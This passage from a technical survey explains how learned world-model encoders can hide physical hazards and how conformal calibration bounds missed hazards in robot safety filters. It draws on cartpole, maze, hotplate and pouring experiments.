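Mootz and colleagues work this out for the two-variable system with $b = 1$, $\ell = 0.5$ and no action. The visible number stays at 0.5, so the barrier value is 0.5 throughout. The hidden number starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and tends towards $0.5/a$. For $a = 0.8$ this limit is 0.625, so the largest hidden value is the 0.8 at the start. The defect, measured from $x_2 = 0$, is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The model is exact, so $\sigma = 0$, and true safety is guaranteed only to be at least $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. A run that starts with $x_2 = 0.8$ has exactly this value at the beginning.

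The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Rate $a$ at which the hidden number shrinks | Largest hidden number | Barrier reads | Defect | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | no limit | 0.5 | infinite | none |

Nothing in the latent space changes from one row to the next.

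Since $-(\sigma + \bar D)$ is negative, the theorem only limits how large a violation can be. To ensure safety, the designer subtracts $\sigma + \bar D$ from the barrier and checks that the controller can still enforce the stricter version. For $a = 0.8$, this means keeping $x_1$ at or below 0.6 instead of 1.

For nonlinear systems, Mootz and colleagues bound the defect without searching every fiber. If the hidden coordinates start within a distance $V_0$ of zero, contract at rate $a$, and receive a push of at most $\kappa$ from the rest of the system, they stay within $V_0 + \kappa/a$ of zero. The defect is then at most $2L_V(V_0 + \kappa/a)$, where $L_V$ limits how fast safety changes along a fiber. In the example with $a = 0.8$, this gives $2 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.625) \approx 1.43$, while the true defect is 0.4. The bound proves that the defect is finite, but it is too loose here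 to certify safety at a barrier value of 0.5.

### Detectability in linear systems

A system is detectable if every part of its state that the measurements never reveal decays to zero by itself. For linear dynamics $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with latent state $z = Cx$ and a safety function that is linear plus a constant, Mootz and colleagues show that safety requires only a weaker property, safety-detectability, which holds if the hidden components of the state that grow have no effect on the safety function. In the two-variable system with $a < 0$ and $c = 0$, the function $1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$ is not safety-detectable but $1 - x_1$ is, although $x_2$ grows without limit in both cases.

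If the safety function passes, then the defect is finite and every barrier that meets the conditions above carries over to the physical system with a finite margin. If it fails, no continuous certificate exists. Both results assume that the initial states and the visible part of the state are bounded, and that no hidden component is exactly on the border between shrinking and growing. The negative result also requires some variety in the initial states and at least one run that does not keep getting safer forever.

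If the test fails, a better controller cannot fix the problem. Two states that differ only in the hidden part produce the same latent states and so receive the same actions. Their difference $d$ therefore follows $\dot d = Ad$ for any controller, even one with memory. The engineer can run the test before training a controller or a barrier, but only if she knows the matrices. For a deep network that encodes images of a table, she doesn't know them, so she would have to estimate the defect from data.

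### Estimating the defect of learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues tried this on the cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole by moving back and forth on a track. The cart must stay within 2 m of the centre, and they measure safety as $h = 1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position in metres.

The first encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on where the cart is, so this encoder loses no prediction accuracy. In two runs with the same pole movement, one cart started at rest in the centre and the other started 1.5 m away, moving at 0.5 m/s. Their latent histories were identical, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

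They then trained small networks to compress the four numbers of the cartpole's state to two. The training loss rewarded accurate latent predictions and imitation of an expert controller. For half of the networks, the loss also included a safety readout, a term that requires a linear function of the latent state to return the cart's position. They trained each version with 30 random seeds. One of the encoders trained without the readout let the cart leave the track and is missing from the last row of the table.

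| | Plain encoders | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in reading out the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Latent-model error $\gamma$, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound, $\alpha = 4$ | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is usable if the barrier can exceed $\sigma + \bar D$, so that at least some latent states would count as safe. The barrier can't exceed 1, so a defect of 0.8 leaves little room for the other terms. Latent-model error would have been a poor guide to which encoder gives better bounds, because the two versions' error ranges overlapped and the version with the better bounds had the higher average error. The ranges of their estimated defects did not overlap. Both versions imitated the expert equally well.

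The number of usable bounds depends on the design parameter $\alpha$, which divides the margin for model error but does not change the defect. The encoders with a readout gave 3, 19, 29 and 30 usable bounds out of 30 at $\alpha = 1, 2, 4$ and $8$, and the plain encoders gave none at any of these values.

Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track, so these results compare what the theorem can guarantee and do not show that the plain encoders were dangerous. The excluded encoder is a warning, though, because in its failed run the cart reached the limit of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26. The defect estimates come from samples and from a search along part of each fiber, and Mootz and colleagues say that they can be too high or too low. They present the method as a diagnostic, do not claim to certify any encoder, and did not build a safety filter. Their encoders received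 the true physical state as input, and training used true states, derivatives and an expert, which image-based world models don't have. The theory covers encoders without memory, so it does not yet extend to an RSSM.

One of their estimates would be practical on a real table. They looked for pairs of recorded states with nearly equal latent states and took the largest difference in true safety within a pair. For the plain encoders, the worst pairs consisted of a cart near the centre and one about 1.5 m away. The engineer could do the same with measured block positions, but she would find a missing leaf only if someone had recorded the table without it.

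### Sets of states and restricted encoders

Mootz and colleagues also describe two approaches that verify safety in latent space under different assumptions about the encoder. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate of the physical state with a bounded error, maps the whole set of possible states through the encoder, and evaluates the latent certificate at the worst point of the resulting set. This revealed certificates that wrongly indicated safety when evaluated only at the estimated point.

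This approach accounts for uncertainty about the encoder's input. Mootz and colleagues point out that a fiber, the set of inputs that the encoder maps to the same latent state, is a property of the encoder, may be unbounded, and does not shrink when the sensors improve. If an encoder ignores the block's position, all positions in the engineer's error range map to one latent state, so the worst point in the resulting latent set is the same as the estimate.

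In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025), Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian divide the learned latent dynamics into finitely many pieces so that they can check temporal logic requirements about the order and timing of events. They restrict the encoder to be convex so that the latent space represents the regions of interest correctly. Mootz and colleagues object that such a restriction does not help with an encoder that is already trained.

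### What training for prediction leaves out

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that accurate prediction doesn't force the encoder to keep everything that matters. The paper considers systems with unstable modes, which are directions in which a small disturbance grows unless the controller corrects it, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. In a linear system, a controller that acts on the latent state alone can stabilise the real system if and only if the encoder keeps every such mode observable.

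Their counterexample splits the state into an unstable part $x_u$ and a stable part $x_s$ that the unstable part does not influence. The encoder keeps only $x_s$ and rescales it to a standard Gaussian. Each next latent state then follows exactly from the current one and the action, so the prediction loss is zero. The Gaussian term that LeWorldModel uses to prevent collapse is also at its minimum, so the encoder minimizes the training objective even though it discards every unstable mode. The two-variable system with $c = 0$ has the same structure.

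The lemma shows that such an encoder can be optimal, but not that training finds one. Toso and colleagues tested this on a cartpole with models trained on images and joint measurements. They approximated each trained predictor by a linear model near the upright position and computed a feedback controller from it. When they trained with only the prediction loss and the Gaussian term, the controller succeeded in none of ten trials. When they added a loss for reconstructing a sequence's actions from its first and last latent states, it succeeded in all ten.

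However, planners that search over action sequences balanced the pole in 90% to 100% of trials even with the models that had failed. Those encoders must therefore have kept enough information about the pole, and the failure came at least partly from the linear approximation. On a simulated two-legged walker, the action loss also made a difference with a search-based planner. The walker covered 9.15 m on average with the action loss, and 0.06 m or 0.66 m without it, depending on the prediction loss. Planning with the true simulator gave 14.43 m.

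Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, reconstructing the actions exactly requires the encoder to keep every direction the actions can reach within the sequence. Exact reconstruction is impossible once the sequence contains more numbers than the latent state or the physical state, so in practice the loss only encourages the encoder to keep these directions. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) adds that this result proves only that a stabilising controller exists, and a designer may be unable to recover it from the learned model. The robot's actions also can't put a missing table leaf back, so the loss doesn't encourage the encoder to represent the leaf.

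In the two-ball task mentioned earlier, the planner must steer a red ball to a target without touching a white one that bounces around by itself. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, the rank correlation between latent distance and the distance between ball positions was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. Planning four steps ahead succeeded in 1.1% of cases. Adding a small network that had to recover features of the balls' positions from the latent state during training raised this to 92.4%.

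The correlation describes the geometry of the latent space, so a value near zero does not prove that the red ball's position is missing. On Reacher, another simulated task, the same kind of model had a correlation of 0.010, and planning still succeeded in 84.8% of cases. On Push-T, which resembles the scene with the block, the model succeeded in 91.2% of cases without the additional network and 95.2% with it. An encoder trained the same way may therefore work well on one task and fail on another.

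### Hazards that the camera does not show

Even the best encoder cannot recover what the sensors did not record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests two such cases on a real Franka arm.

In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A colour camera shows melted wax but not its temperature. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the robot can't tell from its observations whether it is currently violating the constraint. They trained a Dreamer model on 180 recorded lifts and built a safety filter from it using Nakamura and colleagues' reachability method. With the colour camera alone, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

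To find such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label it removes. The estimate was 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared images. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because the classifier on colour images was right 87% of the time but only 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally.

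Kim and colleagues also trained a model that receives only colour images but must also reconstruct the infrared image. Its encoder contained no more information about the current temperature than before (15%), yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. They suggest that the infrared images taught the model that lifting reduces the risk. The robot still could not tell when lifting was necessary, and it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than it did when the filter had an infrared camera.

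In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and it had to avoid spilling. The colour camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, and the encoder's output removed 96% of the uncertainty about the current label. Foreseeing the spill is harder, a problem Kim and colleagues call a prediction gap. When the arm tipped a full bottle 50 times, the colour-only model predicted a failure probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake once.

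For this task, Kim and colleagues kept both models and used the 50 spills to calibrate a conformal threshold on the predicted failure probability, aiming to miss at most 12% of spills. In new trials, each filter let the arm spill from 7 of 50 full bottles (14%), close to the target. The colour-only filter blocked 86% of the pours from full bottles and 82% of those from empty ones, about what one would expect if full and empty bottles shared a latent state. With the touch sensor, the filter blocked 86% of the pours from full bottles but only 40% of those from empty ones.

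## Calibrating a safety prediction directly

Kim and colleagues set the thresholds of their pouring filters on recorded spills, which a person can see and count. The engineer can likewise make her guarantee about something she can measure on the table, either the block's position or whether it falls. A set around a latent state has no such outside reference, because the encoder defines the true latent state.

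### From a latent set to a position

If she already has a latent set, she can add a readout, a small network $g$ that estimates a physical quantity from the latent state. Let $p$ be the block's distance from the edge after the push, measured with a ruler, and let $z$ be the latent state that the encoder computes from the real image after the push. She needs two calibrated statements:

$$\mathbb P(z \in C) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad \mathbb P\big(|p - g(z)| \le q\big) \ge 1-\beta .$$

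The first is the coverage of the latent set $C$. For the second, she encodes the images recorded after her calibration pushes, applies the readout, compares the results with the ruler and takes the conformal quantile of the errors. Together they give

$$\mathbb P\Big(\min_{v\in C} g(v) - q \;\le\; p \;\le\; \max_{v\in C} g(v) + q\Big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\beta .$$

If $z$ lies in $C$, then $g(z)$ lies between the smallest and largest readouts over $C$. If $g(z)$ is also within $q$ of $p$, then $p$ lies within $q$ of that range. The interval can therefore miss $p$ only if at least one of these conditions fails, which has probability at most $\alpha+\beta$ by the union bound.

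Only the second statement uses ruler measurements, so the claim about the block depends on measured positions, however well the latent set covers. With a collapsed encoder, for example, the readout returns the same distance for every push. If the real distances are spread evenly between 0 and 400 mm, the best constant guess is 200 mm and a 95% bound on its error is 190 mm. The resulting interval, 10 to 390 mm, is too wide to be useful, which reveals the encoder failure that the latent set hid.

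The interval can be much wider than necessary. Suppose the latent state has 192 numbers with independent Gaussian prediction errors of standard deviation 0.02, and a linear readout $g$ changes the position by 100 mm per latent unit along one direction. The prediction then contributes a position error of standard deviation 2 mm. Suppose the readout adds its own independent Gaussian error, also of standard deviation 2 mm. With $\alpha=\beta=5\%$, the latent ball has a radius of 0.30, so the readout varies by 30 mm on each side, and $q$ adds 3.9 mm. The resulting interval extends 34 mm on each side and has at least 90% coverage. Directly calibrating the error $|p - g(\hat z)|$ of the position read from the predicted latent state $\hat z$ gives 4.7 mm on each side for the same 90%.

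The direct method needs about as many measured pushes and is the better choice for a single fact. The two-part bound is useful when a planner already works with latent sets, because one set can serve several readouts, though each readout adds its own $\beta$. The readout only needs to be accurate at latent states of real images. Its errors elsewhere in $C$ can widen the interval but can't make it invalid. She must still find the readout's true minimum and maximum over $C$, which is easy for a linear readout and a ball but hard for a deep network, where sampling may miss the worst point.

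In practice, the readout may contribute more error than the predictor. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports position errors on the Square manipulation task. The errors were 25.8 mm for the gripper and 21.9 mm for the object when the positions were read from predicted latent states, and 29.6 mm and 25.3 mm when they were read from the latent states of real images. A better predictor would therefore have helped little. A typical error of 25 mm is tolerable for a block in the middle of a table but far too large for one 20 mm from the edge.

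An accurate readout doesn't show that the model uses the quantity being read. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) found that a probe can extract a physical parameter that doesn't affect the model's forecasts, and that forecasts can depend on a parameter that no linear probe extracts. If friction didn't affect the forecasts, the calibrated latent set would still cover the truth on average, but it would have to be wide enough for every surface.

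### A threshold set on hazards

Often the engineer only wants to know whether the push is a hazard, meaning that it would really end in a failure. Ordinary coverage is a poor target for a yes-or-no question about a rare event. If 1% of pushes send the block over the edge, a monitor that approves everything is right 99% of the time. She can bound the error among the hazards alone, as Nath and colleagues do for their obstacle classifier:

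1. Train a score $s(z,u)$ that is higher for more dangerous combinations of latent state $z$ and action $u$, then freeze it together with the encoder.
2. Collect $n$ hazards that played no part in the training.
3. Let $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated miss rate, and let $\tau$ be the $k$-th smallest of the hazards' scores.
4. Refuse every action whose score is at least $\tau$.

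Suppose the next push is a hazard, exchangeable with the $n$ recorded ones. The filter accepts it only if its score is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$, so

$$\mathbb P\big(\text{accept} \mid \text{hazard}\big) \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; \delta .$$

As in ordinary split conformal prediction, $n$ must be at least $1/\delta - 1$, which means 49 falls for a 2% miss rate.

The bound holds for any encoder and any score, but a bad encoder makes the filter refuse more actions. If the encoder has collapsed, the score can depend only on the action, and the filter has to refuse a three-centimetre push in the middle of the table because the same push is a hazard near the edge. Kim and colleagues' filters also refused more with a worse model on real hardware. With 50 spills and a target of 12%, the threshold is the sixth smallest predicted failure probability. This was 0.24 for the model with a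 touch sensor and 0.02 for the model with only a colour camera, so the camera-only filter stopped any pour with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) was an early use of such thresholds, for a driver warning system and for robotic grasping. It treats the method as a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides cases into categories and calibrates each one separately. Here the category is "unsafe". For a 5% miss rate, about 30 unsafe examples were enough in practice to keep false alarms low. Luo and colleagues also prove that, with $n$ unsafe examples and a target miss rate of $\delta$, any method that uses only the order of the scores must raise false alarms in at least a fraction $1-(1+n)\delta$ of safe cases. With nine recorded falls and a 2% target, this is 80%.

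The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of recorded hazards. An engineer who wants 90% confidence in the particular threshold she has calculated needs more data. Luo and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate that she needs 461 hazards to be 90% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5%, even if the filter catches every one of them. An exact calculation requires only 45 hazards with independent scores, if she sets the threshold at the smallest score.

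Misses can also happen together. Luo and colleagues point out that an average miss rate suits a single driver, who rarely meets more than one dangerous situation, but a company with a large fleet may see many warnings fail at once. They found little such correlation in two driving datasets. A factory that installs the same filter on a hundred tables and then waxes them all on the same day could also see many failures at once.

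The labels can take little human effort to collect. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only has to stop a run when it becomes unsafe. The method compares new states with those where the person intervened, using a nearest-neighbour rule that needs no separate calibration data.

### A maze with a movable block

Every encoder gets the same bound on missed hazards, so encoders differ in how many safe actions their filters reject. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares three designs by this number.

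In the simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one extra block, placed at random in each episode. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and speed. Only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes, and if the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. Mootz and colleagues call an action hazardous when its five pushes, or the braking after them, would bring the ball into contact with the block or a wall.

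Under this definition, a refusal is safe because one step of braking from any state where braking avoids a collision leads to another such state. The ball can therefore leave the recoverable states only when the filter accepts a hazard. But the bound applies to one action at a time. In the recorded data, 16.8% of the actions were hazards. If the same held during use, a 2% miss rate would allow about one accepted hazard in 300 actions, and the probability of at least one in a 60-action episode could be as high as 20%.

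The first design puts a classifier on the planner's latent state of 192 numbers, which comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The second adds a label predictor to the training of the world model, so that one latent state serves both planning and safety. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels to produce a latent state of 20 numbers that only the filter uses. All three designs use the same planner.

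Before building any filter, Mootz and colleagues compare the latent states by counting how often safe and hazardous actions occur in the same state. A network gives practically every image its own vector, so they can't look for exact matches. Instead, they group similar latent states into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins, which makes 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

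Suppose there are three cells. The first holds 50 safe actions and no hazards, the second 30 safe actions and 2 hazards, and the third 20 safe actions and 10 hazards. The overlap is 50 out of 100 safe actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse the 50 safe actions in the second and third cells, but it doesn't have to refuse any others. The same argument works for any number of cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter has to refuse. The fiber defect can't rank the encoders this way, because with a yes-or-no label it equals one as soon as a single fiber contains both outcomes.

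The overlap depends on the size of the cells. Using 200 clusters instead of 100 lowered it from about 96% to 85% for the planner's latent state and from 45% to 37% for the separate encoder. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so overlaps can only be compared at the same resolution. The separate encoder had by far the lowest overlap at all three resolutions tested.

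A trained classifier can separate cases within a cell, so the real filters did better than the overlap suggests. Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on each latent state and calibrated it for a 2% miss rate. They took one hazard from each of 598 episodes, to avoid dependence within an episode, and set the threshold at the 11th smallest score. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. Within a pair, the ball's position, its speed and the action are the same, and only the block's position differs, which makes the action a hazard in one scene and safe in the other.

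| Latent state | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| Trained jointly with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

All three filters meet the promised 2% rate, within the random variation of the test. But the filter on the planner's latent state accepts 15.3% of the hazards that the block causes. Most hazards involve walls, and the filter catches nearly all of those because the ball's position reveals them. The block causes at most roughly an eighth of the hazards, so the overall rate stays near 2%, and testing that rate alone would not reveal the problem.

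The reason is that the encoder had discarded the block, even though it was in the images. The planner's latent states for the two scenes of a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those for unrelated scenes. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it missed the hazard in 19% of the pairs.

Adding labels to the training of the world model changed surprisingly little. Mootz and colleagues trained that version only once, with one weight for the label loss, so a larger weight might have worked better. The refusal rates also depend on the classifier. When they gave the same classifier the true position of everything in the maze, its filter refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter on the separate encoder.

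They then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes, and the goal was reachable in 109 of them. The table gives the share of these 109 that reached the goal or ended with neither goal nor contact, and the share of all 150 that ended in contact.

| Filter | Goal reached | Stopped | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state of the maze | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
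| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Trained jointly with labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer contacts. Contacts occurred in about 7% of episodes, compared with 4% and 1% for the other two latent filters, but those filters stopped the ball in most episodes, which prevented contacts. The calibration hazards came from random actions and the test hazards came from a planner, so the 2% bound didn't formally apply, for the reasons Mittal and Gupta give. Mootz and colleagues name this as the next problem to solve, along with tests on other world models and on hardware.

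### One threshold for each kind of hazard

The engineer could ask for a 2% miss rate among block hazards and, separately, among wall hazards. She doesn't know in advance what the block or the ball would hit in a new push, so she can calibrate a threshold on each kind of hazard and use the lowest. A hazard of any kind then passes only if its score is below the threshold for its own kind, which happens at most 2% of the time.

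Lowering the threshold doesn't help the encoder represent the block. In the scene pairs, the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 116 hazards. To catch them, it would also have to refuse the same action in the 116 matching safe scenes. The guarantee for each kind holds with any encoder, but if the encoder has discarded what distinguishes that kind, meeting the guarantee can require the filter to refuse many safe actions.

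Each kind of hazard also needs its own calibration data. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) calibrates separately for every combination of available sensors, and reports that each group needs at least $1/\alpha$ cases, or about 100 for a stable threshold. Five sensors have 31 combinations, so stable thresholds for all of them would take about 3,100 cases. In the maze, at most about 70 of the 598 calibration hazards can have involved the block, which would be enough for a 2% threshold. Suppose that on a real table one push in a hundred is a hazard, and one hazard in a hundred is of the kind in question. Collecting the 49 hazards needed for a 2% threshold would then take about 490,000 pushes.

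Real collections of robot failures are much smaller. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studies networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Its calibration sets contain 158 to 209 labelled episodes, of which 92 to 120 are failures. If these were spread evenly over the seven types of failure, each type would have 13 to 17, too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 6% for each. Recognising the type is also difficult. On tasks that the network had not seen, the probe named the right type in about 26% of cases, compared with 14% for guessing. On a real robot with unseen tasks, its best version reached 21.7%, compared with 20% for guessing.

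### Calibrated chances of staying safe

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict the probability that a robot will be safe a given number of steps ahead, whereas a threshold gives only a yes or a no. When it runs, their method needs only the robot's recent camera images and actions, not its position or a model of its physics, but it needs safety labels for training.

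They compare a monolithic predictor, which predicts safety directly from images, with a composite one, which forecasts latent states with a world model and uses an evaluator to judge whether the forecast is safe. The tests used a simulated racing car that has to stay on its track, a cartpole whose pole has to stay within 6 degrees of upright, and a small real car with a camera that has to keep to its lane.

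On the racing car, the best composite predictor had F1 scores of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.79 at 60, 120 and 180 steps ahead, compared with 0.88, 0.80 and 0.74 for a monolithic image network. On the other two systems, the same composite predictor was no better than the image network at the longest horizon. Even the best predictor for the racing car misclassified 36% of the unsafe situations as safe at 180 steps.

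The task is difficult partly because an evaluator trained on real images has to assess forecast ones. On the racing car, the image evaluator's F1 score was 0.996 for real images and 0.64 for 500 forecast images that looked markedly different, and it classified 53% of the unsafe ones as safe. Mao and colleagues then adapted the evaluator to each image during use. They altered the image in several ways, such as rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusted the network to give consistent predictions across the altered versions. This needs no labels and reduced the share of unsafe images classified as safe from 53% to 7%.

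To turn the network's output into a probability, they fit a correction on held-out data and then bound the remaining error:

1. Sort the validation cases by predicted chance of safety and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. Draw many samples from each bin, with replacement.
3. In each sample, compute the difference between the average predicted chance and the share of cases that were really safe.
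4. Take the conformal quantile of these differences as the error bound $c$ for the bin.

In a test with a monolithic predictor looking 18 steps ahead and a 95% target, the error on new data fell within the bounds in 96.2% of cases for the racing car, 96.1% for the cartpole and 98.5% for the real car. The average bounds were 0.092, 0.041 and 0.063, respectively. If the racing car's predicted chance of safety in a bin averages 0.90, a bound of 0.092 gives an interval of about 0.81 to 0.99.

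The guarantee applies to the average of a bin. If nine in ten pushes in a bin are certain to be safe and the rest are certain to fail, an interval around 0.90 is correct for the bin's average but wrong for every individual push. Drawing more samples makes the quantile more precise but adds no information about the world, because the samples all come from the same recorded cases. Mao and colleagues state that the guarantee is relative to the fixed set of bins. The coverage on new data is better evidence that the bounds are useful.

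Mao and colleagues report that labelling more than 10,000 images by hand for the real car took 5 to 10 hours. They limit the method to systems whose safety is visible to the sensors, and give the stresses inside an aircraft's structure as a case where it would fail.

### Bounding the gap between model and real trajectories

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, calibrate the physical state over a whole trajectory. Their world model runs in the opposite direction from those described so far, taking a physical state, such as a cart's position and its pole's angle, and generating the image a camera would record. It replaces the camera while they check a controller that acts on images. The physics is given as an equation.

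The model is trained on 10,000 pairs of states and images with two losses. One penalises differences between the generated and the real image, with more weight on dark pixels, where the important objects are. The other penalises differences between the controller's actions on the two images, so the model learns to preserve what the controller reacts to. Earlier models of this kind also take random numbers with no physical meaning as input. A verifier then has to allow for every value of these numbers, which makes the set of possible images much larger.

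The check starts from a small cell of initial states. A program computes a set that contains every image the model could generate from the cell, then every action the controller could take on those images, then every state that could follow, and repeats this for 20 steps. The result is exact enough to prove something about the model, and conformal prediction connects it to the real system. For each calibration run, Geng and colleagues start the real system and the model from the same state and record the largest gap between the two trajectories:

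$$\delta = \max_{t\le T} \lVert s_t - \hat s_t \rVert_1 .$$

If $\Delta$ is the conformal quantile of these gaps, a new real trajectory stays within $\Delta$ of the model's trajectory at every step with probability at least 95%. The program's sets contain the real trajectory with the same probability if the program enlarges them by $\Delta$. The true state $s_t$ is the physical state, so it does not depend on an encoder.

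The tests used three simulated tasks, with the simulator's images standing in for real camera images. The controller had to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright, drive a car up a hill, or bring a pendulum close to upright, and success was judged at step 20. The table gives the share of successful cells that the program could prove successful.

| Task | 95% bound on the gap | Proven, model alone | Proven, with the bound |
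|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

A model with random inputs had bounds of 1.472, 0.054 and 0.358. For the model without random inputs, leaving out the loss on the controller's actions raised the bounds to 0.111, 0.029 and 0.054, so most of the reduction came from removing the random inputs.

For the pole, 0.093 radians is 5.3 degrees, almost half of the permitted 12, which explains why so few cells remained provable. The program did not prove a failing cell successful in any of the tasks, with or without the bound, so the bound prevented no observed mistakes. It does make it possible to state a probability, but it also caused the drop from 85% to 13%.

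The 95% is an average over all starting states. CartPole has 3,600 cells, and suppose a trajectory is equally likely to start in any of them. The 95% could then hold even if every real trajectory starting in 180 of the cells left its sets. In practice, Geng and colleagues enlarge only the set at the final step. This is enough for a goal that only has to be met at step 20, but the engineer's block must stay on the table at every step, so she would have to enlarge all the sets. She would also need an equation for the sliding block and a state that includes everything the camera's view depends on, including whether a table leaf is missing.

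### Failures that nobody has labelled

A threshold calibrated on recorded hazards covers only similar hazards. If all the recorded failures are falls over the edge, the 2% does not apply to a push that cracks the block or traps a cable under it. An engineer with no examples of a failure can still calibrate on normal runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot. It takes the largest anomaly score in each normal run and flags a new run whose score exceeds a high quantile of these values. Like UNISafe's threshold, this limits false alarms but not missed failures. According to the paper, worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change of operator can also make the calibrated rate wrong.

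A filter guaranteed to miss at most 2% of hazards can still miss every hazard of a kind that makes up less than 2% of them, even if the recorded hazards include that kind. A kind that makes up 0.5% of hazards has about a 5% chance of not appearing among 598 independent recorded hazards.

The engineer can stage some of these failures if she thinks of them in advance. For example, she can take the leaf off the table, put a cushion on the floor and record fifty falls, which is enough for a 2% threshold on that kind of fall. The threshold is valid only when the missing leaf is like hers and the block starts in the places she chose.
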